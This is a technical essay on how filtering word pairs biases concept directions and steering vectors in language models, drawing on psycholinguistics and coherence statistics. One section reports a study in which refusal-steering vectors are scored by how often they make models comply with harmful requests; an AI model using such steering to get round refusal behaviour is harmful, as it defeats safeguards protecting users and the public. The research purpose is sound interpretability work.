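Here u, k and e are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The mean of all pairs is u + 0.4k + 0.4e, and its cosine with any pair of either kind is about 0.90.

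Now a filter drops the job titles. The mean becomes u + 0.8k, so the shift is 0.4k − 0.4e, which matches the covariance formula. The cosine with a family word rises from 0.90 to 1, and the cosine with a job title falls from 0.90 to 0.61. Collecting more family words won't raise the job-title cosine, which is 0.61 whether there are 10 pairs or 10,000.

If k and e are both part of gender, the filter has narrowed the concept. But if e represents word frequency, perhaps because the female job titles are much rarer than the male ones, the same fall to 0.61 is harmless.

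The next table covers all the possibilities. In each row, the target is the average of all pairs after removing whatever counts as contamination, and the numbers are cosines with that target.

| Which components belong to gender | All pairs | Family words only |
|---|---|---|
| u, k and e | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| u and k | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| u and e | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| only u | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Filtering helps only in the second row, and only a little there, because the filtered direction contains more k than the average pair does. If the researcher wanted a direction for family words alone, the same filter would raise the cosine from 0.90 to 1.

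The last row is perhaps the least expected, because filtering out one of the two contaminants, k and e, makes the direction worse. In the full list each is diluted to 0.4, while the filtered list has one of them at its full strength of 0.8. A mixed list of imperfect pairs can be better than a uniform one, because flaws partly cancel only when they differ. This is a particular problem for selection by coherence, which favors pairs with the same flaw.

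The four rows have identical vectors and differ only in what k and e mean, so no calculation on the vectors can show which row is right. To decide, a researcher has to say which words the direction is for, and then find evidence that doesn't come from the pairs.

### Which words is the direction for?

Even if u, k and e all belong to gender, dropping the job titles may not be a mistake. Suppose a researcher is studying stories about families, where 90 per cent of the gendered words are family words. The right average for these stories is u + 0.72k + 0.08e. The direction from the full list, which is half family words and half job titles, has a cosine of 0.93 with this average, and the direction from family words alone has a cosine of nearly 1. For job advertisements, where the proportions are reversed, the cosines are 0.93 for the full list and 0.67 for family words alone.

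We can't say definitively whether a filter has biased a direction without specifying a target population, which is the set of cases the estimate is meant to describe. The full candidate list isn't automatically the right one. For example, the mixture of family words, animals and titles in the Bigger Analogy Test Set doesn't match any particular kind of text.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar view about the linear representation hypothesis in general. They argue that the claim that a feature is represented linearly is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the distribution of test cases. In one of their examples, GloVe word vectors from 2014 gave the right answer to 75 per cent of the questions in one analogy test, but to fewer than 30 per cent in the Bigger Analogy Test Set. The vectors were similar and the method was the same,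 so most of the difference presumably came from the relations and words in the two tests.

Park and colleagues also choose a population, though for a different purpose. Their causal inner product counts every token in the vocabulary equally. They note that unrelated concepts may well be correlated in ordinary text, as gender and occupation probably are in English. A direction meant for ordinary text therefore needs a different population from the equally weighted vocabulary.

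### Psychologists and their word lists

Psycholinguists have argued about similar problems for half a century. Herbert H. Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) criticized the statistics then used in psychological research on language. As Erika Hoff recalled the argument in a mailing-list exchange with Gelman (2012), *using words or trials as subjects*, the words in an experiment are a sample of words, much as its participants are a sample of people. The fallacy is to analyze the results as if the chosen words were the whole language.

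Testing the male⇒female direction on thousands of sentences doesn't make up for having estimated it from 11 pairs. The same problem arises in reading experiments. Suppose 100 people read ten nouns and ten verbs, and take longer over the verbs. Testing another 100 people makes the result for those 20 words more precise, but does little to show that verbs in general take longer, because these ten may be difficult ones.

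Ignoring the variation between words can produce many false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments to measure how often the usual tests report an effect that isn't there. They examined one test that accounts for variation between people and another that accounts for variation between words. In extreme cases, each gave false alarms at least ten times as often as intended, which would mean at least half the time for a test with the customary rate of 5 per cent. Tests that account for both kinds of variation were very conservative when the words varied little, which made them more likely to miss a real effect.

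Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, argue that not every study needs such tests. They reject the routine of analyzing data once by participant and once by word, and point out that an experimenter can also control variation between words through the design, for example by matching the words in one condition with those in the other.

Filtering counterfactual pairs is close to matching them, and matching gets harder with each added property. Cutler (1981), in *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, asked in her subtitle whether psycholinguists would still be able to run any experiments in 1990. According to Lewis and Vladeanu (2006), her point was that the number of variables to control was growing so fast that the research would become impossible. The same problem arises with word pairs. A list of 50 shrinks to about 4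 if a researcher requires single tokens, one part of speech, equal frequency, equal capitalization and equal intensity, and each rule independently keeps 60 per cent of the pairs.

The psychologist Paul Meehl had raised a different objection in 1970. Matching two groups on one variable can make them differ more on others, and the cases that can be matched may not be typical of either group. Requiring the female word in a gender pair to be as common as the male one would probably favor pairs such as mother and father or bride and groom. The resulting direction would be less contaminated by word frequency, but it might partly reflect family life as well as gender.

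### What happens when someone picks the words again

*The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the choice of words can matter. It used 1,081 one-syllable English words, each of which about 30 people had tried to identify through background chatter. Studies in this field often pick two short lists of words, one with a high value of some property and one with a low value, match the lists on everything else, and compare how well people recognize them. Because Liben-Nowell and colleagues had results for every word, they could repeat this selection as often as they liked.

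They first chose words knowing the results. For each of three properties, they found two matched lists of 50 words that showed a strong positive effect, and two other lists from the same pool that showed a strong negative one. One of the properties was word frequency, which does help people recognize words, but the choice of words could reverse even that effect.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues then had a computer choose matched lists 5,000 times for each property, without using the results. In the full set of words, frequency and the number of similar-sounding words both had a clear effect. With matched lists, the frequency effect appeared in only 73 per cent of the runs, and the effect of the number of similar-sounding words in 54 per cent. The third property was the share of a word's similar-sounding words that also sound like one another. Earlier studies with matched lists had reported that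 it affects recognition, but the full set showed no effect. Only 105 of the 5,000 runs showed one, 64 in one direction and 41 in the other.

The two parts of the study correspond to the two kinds of error in a concept direction. Choosing lists without seeing the results mostly reduced precision, so real effects were often missed. Choosing them by their results could produce almost any answer, because it maximizes the covariance between the result and the choice. A single-token filter falls between these cases. It doesn't depend directly on the direction of a pair's difference vector, but it does depend on word frequency, which may be related to that direction. A filter that keeps the pairs that agree with the others is closer to choosing by results, because it selects pairs using the same vectors that the researcher wants to summarize.

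The comparison is limited because Liben-Nowell and colleagues deliberately searched for the most extreme lists, and nobody has shown that filtering word pairs produces anything so distorted. They also had the great advantage of data on every word in the pool. They recommend using larger sets of words that better represent the population, and accounting for other properties in the analysis instead of by selecting words. This advice is harder to follow for gender because few gender pairs exist.

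### A test from outside the list

Even with a representative list, a component like e could be part of gender or contamination. Steering may not settle which. Park and colleagues' male⇒female steering vector makes queen more likely relative to king, but in the model's last layer this effect depends only on the steering vector and the king–queen difference, whatever the context. If queen is the rarer word, a steering vector contaminated with frequency could produce the effect partly because of the contamination.

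A more informative test uses pairs that reverse the usual relation between gender and word frequency, the suspected contaminant. Baroness is rarer than baron, but widower is rarer than widow, and groom is probably rarer than bride. A researcher could set aside pairs like the last two before applying any filter, then compare the filtered and unfiltered directions on them. If the filter removed the effect of frequency and left gender intact, the filtered direction should do better on these held-out pairs and about as well on ordinary ones. If it does worse on ordinary job titles matched for frequency, the filter has probably removed part of the gender concept.

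## Does filtering remove contamination?

Pairs like widow and widower would directly test whether a filter had removed contamination by word frequency. Even without that test, there is good reason to expect filtering to help, especially when the list of pairs is short.

### The case for filtering

To keep prince and princess on the list, a researcher could use the vector for "prin" in place of the missing vector for "princess". But the model uses the "prin" vector to predict the start of every word whose first token is "prin", and only the next token, "cess", identifies the word as "princess".

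A word fragment can carry little information about gender, as one of Park and colleagues' steering experiments shows. After the words "The prince matured and eventually became the", LLaMA-2 ranks "king" first and the fragment "em" second. When they steer the model towards female, "king" drops out of the top five, but "em" stays there at every strength and ranks first at a middle one. Emperor and empress both start with these letters, so "em" may fit a man or a woman equally well. If the tokenizer splits both words after "em", they share the same first token, and subtracting its vector for one word from its vector for the other gives exactly zero.

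Ambiguous words cause a different problem. An unembedding vector is the same in every context, so a word with two meanings has one vector for both. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, ran into this when they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B write "bank" in place of "treasury". As a baseline, they subtracted the input embedding of "treasury" from that of "bank" and added the result inside the model. Given a sentence about moving public reserves, the steered model continued with "bank of the river, away from the rising flood". They then built a vector from lists of clues that point to the financial meaning, such as "teller" and "account", and the model wrote "bank for safekeeping". This single example involves input embeddings rather than unembedding vectors, but it is the kind of error one would expect from a vector that mixes two meanings.

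A few bad pairs can also skew the mean of a short list. Suppose four of five pairs differ by the true direction u, and the fifth differs by a perpendicular vector twice as long. The mean is then about 27 degrees away from u. In a list of 50 pairs, the same bad pair would tilt the mean by only about 2 degrees. Park and colleagues had just five pairs for adjective⇒un + adjective, so one bad pair could have tilted that mean a lot.

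Filters don't have to be very accurate to help. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the benefit of selecting steering examples that also applies to word pairs. Suppose half of 100 candidate pairs are contaminated in the same way, and a filter keeps 80 per cent of the clean pairs and 10 per cent of the contaminated ones. That leaves 40 clean pairs and 5 contaminated ones, so the contaminated share falls from 50 to 11 per cent, and the contamination in the mean falls to 22 per cent of what it was.

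The formula assumes that the kept pairs are typical of their group. A filter that keeps clean pairs that are unusual for their group can remove one contaminant and introduce another. Bodin and colleagues checked this assumption on their own data.

### Whole words that are also pieces

The single-token filter keeps fragments like "prin" out of the average, but it doesn't ensure that a surviving token stands only for the word on the list. For example, the French tokens "bas" and "est" also begin English words. Park and colleagues list 11 such words, including "basalt" and "estrogen", but don't quantify the noise they cause.

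"Est" is also ambiguous within French. Park and colleagues translate it as "east", but it more often means "is". The model therefore uses the same vector to predict the verb in most French sentences containing "est", the start of "estuary" in some English ones, and occasionally the compass direction. Subtracting the vector for "east" from it would give a poor measure of the difference between English and French.

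Some of this noise averages out. Basalt and estrogen have little in common, so their effects on the French vectors probably point in different directions and shrink in the average as the list grows. But if many of the French tokens also begin English words, they may share a component that marks the start of a longer word, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

The filter may even favor such words. About 90 per cent of LLaMA-2's training text is English. If Meta built the vocabulary from a similar mixture, a French word was more likely to become a token when English words contained the same string of letters. Requiring single tokens would then select French words that also serve as pieces of English ones. This is speculative, but it would be easy to count how many of the 46 French words paired with English ones do so.

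### Differences in frequency within a pair

The single-token filter removes some frequency contamination, because both words in a pair have to be common enough to get their own token. For example, suppose three male words each occur 200 times per million words, and their female partners occur 100, 25 and 5 times. The male words are 2, 8 and 40 times as common, a geometric mean of 8.6. If the vocabulary includes only words that occur at least 20 times per million, the last pair drops out and the mean ratio falls to 4, so much of the imbalance remains.

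Park and colleagues estimated the frequent⇒infrequent direction from 32 pairs of single-token words, and it gives some evidence of what contamination remains in real pairs. Under the ordinary inner product, it overlaps with many concepts that should be separate from it. Park and colleagues show the overlaps as colors on a chart, without printing the values.

This result has several possible explanations. The pairs for other concepts may also differ in frequency, as actor and actress probably do, and the frequency pairs may also differ in other concepts, as bad and terrible do. Some of the overlap may also be meaningless, since the training objective doesn't fix the ordinary angles. The result is a good reason to suspect frequency contamination, but it doesn't measure how much each concept has.

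The causal inner product reduces these overlaps by changing how researchers measure angles, but it does not change the average difference vector. Suppose an estimated gender direction is (1, 2), where the first number is gender and the second is frequency contamination, and the vocabulary's variance is 1 for gender and 25 for frequency. The cosine between this direction and pure frequency is 0.89 under the ordinary inner product and 0.37 under the causal one. Dividing each number by its variance gives the steering vector (1, 0.08), which is nearly free of the contamination.

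The correction works here because frequency varies widely across the vocabulary. If the variance of frequency were 0.25, the causal inner product would raise the cosine from 0.89 to 0.97, and the steering vector would be (1, 8). Dividing by the variance suppresses contaminants that vary widely and amplifies those that vary little.

The benefit also depends on the model. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary inner product already puts most separable concepts at nearly right angles. Park and colleagues found that in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the ordinary inner product doesn't capture meaning but the causal one does.

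### The fragments come back

Park and colleagues leave fragments out of the word pairs, but they compute the covariance for the causal inner product from all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The fragment "Prin" therefore can't contribute to the gender direction, but it still affects how they measure that direction and turn it into a steering vector.

This could matter if whole words and fragments occupy different regions of the space. Suppose the vocabulary is half whole words and half fragments, and along one dimension each group has a variance of 1 but their averages are 10 apart. The variance of the whole vocabulary is then 26. The correction divides by 26, even though whole words vary by only 1. That helps if the dimension only separates words from fragments, but if it also encodes part of the words' meaning, the correction suppresses that part too.

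Fragments also make it harder to interpret the assumption that a token's values on separable concepts are unrelated, since "prin" has no clear value for language or gender.

As a check, Park and colleagues plotted these values for every token in the vocabulary and found them uncorrelated for separable concepts. However, this follows from what they had already shown. If v and w are two concept directions, their steering vectors are Cov(γ)⁻¹v and Cov(γ)⁻¹w, and the covariance of the tokens' values on them is

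(Cov(γ)⁻¹v)ᵀ Cov(γ) (Cov(γ)⁻¹w) = vᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

The right-hand side is the causal inner product of v and w, so whenever it is close to zero, the values must be nearly uncorrelated. Computing the correlation for whole words alone would be a more informative test, because this equation wouldn't guarantee the result.

### What ambiguity filters leave and add

The part-of-speech rule that Gladkova and colleagues used for grammatical relations can't detect when a noun has two meanings. Wang and colleagues filter by meaning, accepting a noun only if one WordNet sense accounts for at least 70 per cent of its uses. "Bank" passed this filter, but their baseline still produced a sentence about a river. A less common meaning can evidently remain in a word's vector and affect what the model writes.

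A stricter rule would exclude "bank", but it would also shift the list towards rarer words, as with the unambiguous animals. Gladkova and colleagues warn that rarity itself worsens performance on analogy questions. An ambiguity filter can therefore replace vectors that mix several meanings with vectors the model has learned less well.

Whether a word contaminates a list can also depend on the concept. Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, then applied four filters that left about 130. One check dropped any list with a near-synonym of the answer, because it would give the answer away. When they moved from words to behaviors, the same check removed "truthful" from the clues for "honest". They judged that it was removing legitimate clues and turned it off. Their main results compare the finished vectors with other methods, so they don't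 show how much the filters contributed.

### Selected examples against random ones

Bodin and colleagues compared selected examples with random ones for steering refusal, using requests from seven safety datasets paired with either refusals or answers. They subtracted the model's average internal state for requests with answers from its average for requests with refusals, then used the difference to steer the model.

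The examples were ranked by several scores meant to estimate how likely a model was to have seen each one in training. The "gap" score measures how close each token of a response is to the model's top prediction. Min-K%++ uses the least expected fifth of the tokens. A consensus ranking combines the scores.

For each ranking, Bodin and colleagues kept the 128 highest-ranked refusals and the 128 highest-ranked answers. They compared the resulting vector with vectors from the lowest-ranked examples, from ten random draws of the same size, and from the whole pool.

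They tested the vectors on Tülu-3-8B, an open model trained on three of the seven datasets, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't known to have been trained on any of them. The table gives the share of test prompts on which a vector could reverse the model's behavior without making the text degenerate. It averages over harmful requests, where success means the model complies, and harmless ones, where success means it refuses.

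| Examples used | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gap score | 0.979 | 0.885 |
| Lowest gap score | 0.973 | 0.937 |
| Highest Min-K%++ | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| Lowest Min-K%++ | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| Highest consensus rank | 0.979 | 0.837 |
| Lowest consensus rank | 0.959 | 0.933 |
| Ten random draws, mean and range | 0.966 (0.949–0.981) | 0.943 (0.929–0.965) |
| Whole pool | 0.973 | 0.950 |

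The standard errors for the single vectors are between 0.007 and 0.012 for Tülu and between 0.011 and 0.019 for Llama. They include uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, but not from mistakes by the language model that judged the responses.

On Tülu, selection helped slightly or not at all. The highest-ranked examples beat the random draws by 0.009 to 0.014, and the 95 per cent interval for the gap score's advantage runs from −0.001 to 0.029. The best random draw did better than every selected set. Almost all the vectors succeeded on at least 95 per cent of the prompts, which left little room to improve.

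On Llama, selecting the highest-ranked examples gave worse results than choosing examples at random, by 0.058 to 0.454. All three selected sets scored below the worst of the ten random draws, and even the lowest-ranked examples did better than the highest-ranked ones.

### How selection turned the vector

Bodin and colleagues also examined how selection affected the vector's direction. They repeated the selection within each dataset, this time keeping a third of the examples. Vectors from random thirds had an average cosine of about 0.99 with the vector for the full dataset. Vectors from the highest- or lowest-scoring thirds had cosines of 0.89 to 0.98 on Tülu and 0.85 to 0.97 on Llama. The sets were the same size, so the lower cosines came from selecting examples by score.

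The formula for the benefit of filtering requires the selected examples to be typical of their groups, and they weren't. The departure was largest for Min-K%++ on Llama, where the highest-scoring refusals were 1.5 standard deviations closer to the answers than the lowest-scoring refusals. The corresponding shift for answers was only 0.1. Whether an example survived filtering therefore covaried with the quantity being averaged, and the covariance differed between the two groups.

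The 128 refusals and 128 answers that Min-K%++ selected for Llama also came from different mixes of datasets. WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the refusals and 74 of the answers. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, a random draw would include about 23 refusals and 28 answers from it. The selected vector therefore partly captured the difference between datasets, so the filter had added contamination.

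However, a vector can change direction without steering any worse. On Tülu, some of the selected sets gave vectors with a cosine of only about 0.81 with the vector for the whole pool, and these steered as well as vectors from random sets. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly found that seven ways of phrasing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction is free of contamination.

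The comparison with word pairs is indirect because these examples are whole requests and the scores differ from all three word-pair filters. But being a single token also suggests that a word was common in a model's training text, so the single-token filter could favor atypical pairs for a similar reason.

A result from a related field also counts against dropping imperfect pairs. *Not All Pairs Align* (2026) trains models to match audio with visual material, using pairs that correspond to varying degrees. Removing pairs with alignment scores below 0.4 gave worse retrieval than keeping every pair, and a threshold of 0.7 was worse still. Giving poorly aligned pairs less weight improved every retrieval measure, so they evidently contained useful information. But a bad pair may do more damage to an average of a few dozen vectors than to a model trained on many examples.

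### Filters for agreement

Braun's thesis also contains some of the best evidence that agreement among training examples matters. Across 36 datasets of behaviors, he found that steering was more reliable when the differences between training examples pointed in similar directions. This suggests that dropping the examples that disagree with the rest might make steering more reliable.

Braun compared different datasets, not the same dataset before and after filtering, so the comparison doesn't show that filtering makes a behavior easier to steer. If examples disagree because some of them are bad, dropping the bad ones should help. But if they disagree because the behavior has no single direction, dropping examples would raise the measured agreement without making the behavior easier to steer.

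Filtering can also make the results it selects look good. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into simpler components, to propose candidate steering vectors, and then filters them. To measure the filter's contribution, it also puts randomly chosen steering vectors through the same steps. At least one random vector survived in seven combinations of model and layer. In five of those seven, the survivors beat the ordinary difference of means on a measure of how well a vector captures a concept. The autoencoder's candidates still did better than the random ones in six of the seven, and more of them survived, 36 against 13. This filter was applied to finished vectors, not word pairs, but a high cosine among pairs selected for agreement may likewise result from the selection.

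Agreement filters can't remove a component that all the pairs share. The clue lists for "treasury" and "bank" are an example, though they were filtered differently. All of the roughly 130 pairs of lists passed the four filters, and the vector reliably turned "treasury" into "bank". But when the model was about to write "lender" or "branch", steering produced some other related word. Every pair had "treasury" on the same side, so the average included whatever was specific to that word, and checking whether the pairs agreed would not have revealed this.

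### What each filter does to contamination

| Filter | Removes | Leaves | Can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | fragments in place of words; pairs with a very rare word | tokens that also begin other words; multiple meanings; smaller differences in frequency | a bias towards common words, and perhaps towards French words that double as pieces of English ones |
| Unambiguous words | words with several parts of speech, or without one dominant meaning, depending on the rule | less common meanings; tokens that also begin other words; differences in frequency | rare words with less reliable vectors |
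| Agreement | pairs whose differences are unlike the rest | any contamination that most pairs share | more weight for a flaw that the kept pairs share |

The first column largely follows from the rules, so it doesn't show that the final direction is cleaner. "Bas", "est" and "bank" are examples of what filters leave behind, while the overlap with frequent⇒infrequent is suggestive. The last column is the least certain. The survival counts are good evidence of a bias towards common words, but the other entries are arguments about what could happen with word pairs. *Genesis Steering* shows that selection can add contamination, though with a different filter and kind of example.

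## Does agreement among the kept pairs show that the concept has one direction?

An agreement filter keeps pairs that point in similar directions, so it would produce some agreement whatever the pairs were. Agreement among the kept pairs therefore doesn't by itself show that the concept has a single direction. It is stronger evidence after a token or ambiguity filter, because those filters don't select for agreement. How much stronger depends on how researchers measure agreement and what they compare it with.

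### Measuring coherence

The simplest measure of coherence is the average cosine between the pairs' difference vectors and their mean. It has a flaw. Each vector is part of the mean, so even unrelated vectors agree with it a little. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out how much. Scale the n difference vectors, which they call offsets, to length one, and write them as u₁ to uₙ. The offset concentration score, or OCS, is the average cosine between two different pairs:

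OCS = Σ uᵢ·uⱼ / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

The average cosine with the mean of these vectors is then

cosine with the mean = √(1/n + OCS × (n − 1)/n)

If the difference vectors of 50 pairs are all orthogonal, the OCS is zero, but each vector's cosine with the mean is still √(1/50), or about 0.14. With 4 pairs, the number Park and colleagues had for pronoun⇒possessive, it is 0.5. A filter therefore raises the cosine with the mean by shortening the list, even if it drops pairs at random.

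Park and colleagues' leave-one-out test avoids the problem by comparing each pair with the mean of the others, so unrelated vectors score zero on average. The table compares the two measures for lists of different lengths. Its last two columns assume that any two pairs have a cosine of 0.1.

| Pairs | Unrelated pairs: cosine with the mean | OCS of 0.1: cosine with the mean | OCS of 0.1: cosine with the mean of the others |
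|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

As the list shrinks, the ordinary measure rises and the leave-one-out measure falls, although the pairs agree equally well in every row. Someone who reports the ordinary measure before and after filtering will see an improvement that may come only from the shorter list.

### Better than random pairs

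In Park and colleagues' leave-one-out test, the word pairs for every concept except thing⇒part lined up along a common direction better than random word pairs did. They are less definite in their appendix than in the main text, writing that "some concepts, such as" thing⇒part have no such direction. They show the results as histograms without a summary score, so the exact number of concepts that pass depends partly on how one reads the charts.

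They also measured projections, not cosines. If v₍₋ᵢ₎ is the direction estimated without pair i, the projection is

⟨v₍₋ᵢ₎, dᵢ⟩ = length of dᵢ × cosine between dᵢ and v₍₋ᵢ₎

A difference vector of length 10 that has a cosine of 0.2 with the concept direction has a projection of 2 onto it. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 is much better aligned with that direction, but its projection is only 0.9.

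Comparison with random pairs is a weak test, because a concept's pairs only need larger projections than unrelated pairs such as "bread" and "seven". The causal inner product gives the vocabulary a variance of one in every direction. The difference between two random tokens therefore has a variance of two, and its projection onto any concept's direction has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

A harder test would keep the same words and swap their partners, so that king goes with woman and man with queen. This makes no difference to the mean:

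(queen − king) + (woman − man) = (woman − king) + (queen − man)

Since the mean stays the same, the average projection onto it does too. Leaving a pair out lowers the average for the swapped pairs somewhat, but this matters less as the list grows. Large projections therefore show that the male and female words lie in different regions of the space. They are much weaker evidence that the step from king to queen is the same as the step from man to woman, as the strict definition requires.

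### Shuffling the partners

Fournier and colleagues built their second measure, the pairing consistency score or PCS, around this test. They shuffle the second words of a list, compute the cosines between the shuffled difference vectors, and compare these with the cosines for the correct pairs:

PCS = average over 50 shuffles of AUC(correct cosines, shuffled cosines)

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen cosine from the correct pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs. Suppose the correct cosines are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the shuffled ones are 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The correct cosine is higher in 7 of the 9 comparisons, so the AUC is 0.78. If the pairing made no difference, the AUC would be 0.5.

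Fournier and colleagues applied both scores to the 40 relations of the Bigger Analogy Test Set, using word2vec, an older set of word vectors trained on Google News. They also made mismatched lists, for example by randomly pairing singular nouns with past-tense verbs. The table gives the average scores for each type of relation.

| | Inflection | Derivation | Facts about the world | Dictionary relations |
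|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCS, correct pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| OCS, shuffled partners | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| OCS, mismatched lists from the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| OCS, mismatched lists from different types | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| PCS, correct pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

The correct pairs have the highest OCS only for inflection. For the other three types of relation, some of the mismatched lists have a higher OCS than the correct pairs. The mismatched lists all have a PCS of about 0.5, as expected.

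If all the country names lie close together and all the capitals lie close together somewhere else, any line from a country to a capital points roughly the same way. The line from France to Beijing is then nearly parallel to the line from China to Paris. Pairs that consist entirely of random words have an OCS of zero, so comparing with random pairs, as Park and colleagues did, can't detect this effect.

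Fournier and colleagues also tested the token vectors of GPT-2, which, unlike word2vec, is the same kind of language model as LLaMA. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score the next one, so these are also its unembedding vectors. The PCS was 0.651 for inflection and 0.732 for derivation, but only 0.513 for facts about the world and 0.508 for dictionary relations, which is close to chance. Each score is an average over ten relations, so a single relation, such as gender, may have scored much higher.

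How much a low PCS matters depends on what the direction is used for. Separating male words from female ones may only require the two groups to lie in different regions, but turning "king" into "queen" rather than "woman" requires consistent pairing.

### Agreement as a result of selection

None of these measures helps if the researcher has already used agreement to choose the pairs. Suppose a few trusted pairs give a direction, and a filter keeps the quarter of the candidates that line up with it best. If the candidates are random vectors in d dimensions, their cosines with the direction average zero and have a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The top quarter of a normal distribution lies 1.27 standard deviations above the average, so

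average cosine of the kept quarter ≈ 1.27 / √d

This gives 0.18 for 50 dimensions and 0.02 for 4,096.

The right value of d is usually smaller than the number of entries in a vector, because word vectors vary more in some dimensions than in others. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) drew 100,000 random sets of four words from word2vec and computed the cosine between two differences in each set. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.09, as expected in about 123 dimensions, although the vectors have 300 entries.

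With that figure, if a filter keeps 50 of 200 unrelated pairs, the kept pairs have an average cosine of only 0.11 with the chosen direction. But averaging the 50 pairs cancels much of what they don't share, so their mean has a cosine of about 0.63 with that direction. The filter has largely reproduced the direction the researcher started from.

Leaving one pair out after filtering doesn't undo the selection, because that pair also had to pass the filter. In this example, the kept pairs would have an average leave-one-out cosine of about 0.07 instead of zero. Shuffling doesn't undo the selection either, because the filter selected only the correct pairs for agreement, so the PCS would tend to exceed 0.5 even for an arbitrary list.

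Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping, a term that Kriegeskorte and colleagues made widely known in 2009. If a researcher uses a brain scan to pick out the regions that respond most strongly to faces, and then measures their response with the same scan, the result will be too high, and it will be above zero even if the scan contains only noise. The usual remedy is to select with one set of data and measure with another. For word pairs, this means setting a pair aside before filtering and scoring it even if the filter would have dropped it.

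A filter can create only limited agreement among unrelated pairs. The 50 kept pairs have an OCS of only 0.013. This is large enough to matter when compared with the 0.031 that Fournier and colleagues found for dictionary relations, but too small to explain a strongly coherent concept. The causal inner product should reduce the effect further, because it makes all 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 count equally.

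A filter can do more harm when the list mixes several kinds of related pairs. In the earlier example, family words differ by u + 0.8k and job titles by u + 0.8e. Suppose a list has six family pairs and four job titles. The mean lies closer to the majority, so the family pairs have a cosine of 0.94 with it and the job titles 0.85. A filter that requires a cosine of at least 0.9 drops all the job titles. The six remaining pairs agree perfectly and would pass a leave-one-out test, even though their cosine with the job titles is only 0.61.

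Park and colleagues did not choose pairs for agreement, so their leave-one-out result isn't circular in this way. The procedure in Cultural Cartography's tutorial would create this circularity because it ranks candidate pairs by PairDir, the agreement score from Boutyline and Johnston's *Forging Better Axes*. The ranking may well find good pairs, but the researcher can't then cite a high PairDir score as evidence that the list is good.

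### Coherent pairs that give different answers

Agreement may be too weak for a researcher's purpose even when it doesn't come from selection. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among ten gender pairs, including she and he, woman and man, and mother and father. Nobody had chosen the pairs by that measure, and the average cosine between two of their difference vectors was 0.5, more than five standard deviations above chance.

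Zhang and colleagues used each of ten pairs separately to classify 320 professions as male or female, based on which side of the pair's difference vector each profession fell on. They measured agreement among the ten classifications with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.45 and 0.42 for two measures based directly on the difference vectors, and 0.29 for one based on a profession's neighboring words. With the first two measures, only about a quarter of the professions got the same classification from all ten pairs. With one of those two, "surgeon" was classified as male using the pair "she" and "he" but as female using "woman" and "man".

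Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so about a third of randomly oriented word vectors would fall on the positive side of one and the negative side of the other. Zhang and colleagues found roughly this rate when they replaced man and woman with king and queen, with 28 per cent of the professions changing sides.

Averaging over several pairs should help. If the quirks of different pairs are unrelated, two separate lists of ten such pairs would give directions with a cosine of about 0.91, and the two directions would disagree about which side a random word falls on only about 14 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test averages, so their results are stronger evidence against relying on one pair than against concept directions in general.

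They also compared the pairs with two outside standards. One was a set of 58 words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of traits considered desirable in men or in women. The other was a set of 26 animal names with a definite sex, such as lioness and rooster. On the simplest measure, the pair mother and father did best on the traits (kappa 0.45) but scored only 0.23 on the animals. Man and woman was among the best pairs on the animals (0.54) but was close to chance on the traits (0.07).

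The best pair depended on which words were being classified. If gender had one direction and the pairs differed only in how precisely they measured it, the same pairs should do well on both lists. But the animal list is short, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### Lists that separate words well

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 well-known papers on measuring bias and tested them on vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and book reviews. In one test, they used six published lists of female words to measure how closely women were associated with unpleasantness in two genres of book review. The lists gave similar results for romance novels, but the results for history and biography varied so much that researchers using different lists could have reached different conclusions.

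Their main measure of quality is how far apart a direction places the two sets of words that define it. They rank the whole vocabulary along the direction and take the difference between the two sets' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They call this score coherence, but it measures separation, and it can be high even when the word pairs' difference vectors aren't parallel.

Lists of words for female and male relatives scored 0.909. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.050, partly because some names, such as Harris and Robinson, were on both. The measure is therefore useful for spotting lists that can't work. But a list of words like "mile" and "yards" scored almost 1 against a list of words like "example" and "explanation", even though the contrast between them isn't a recognizable concept.

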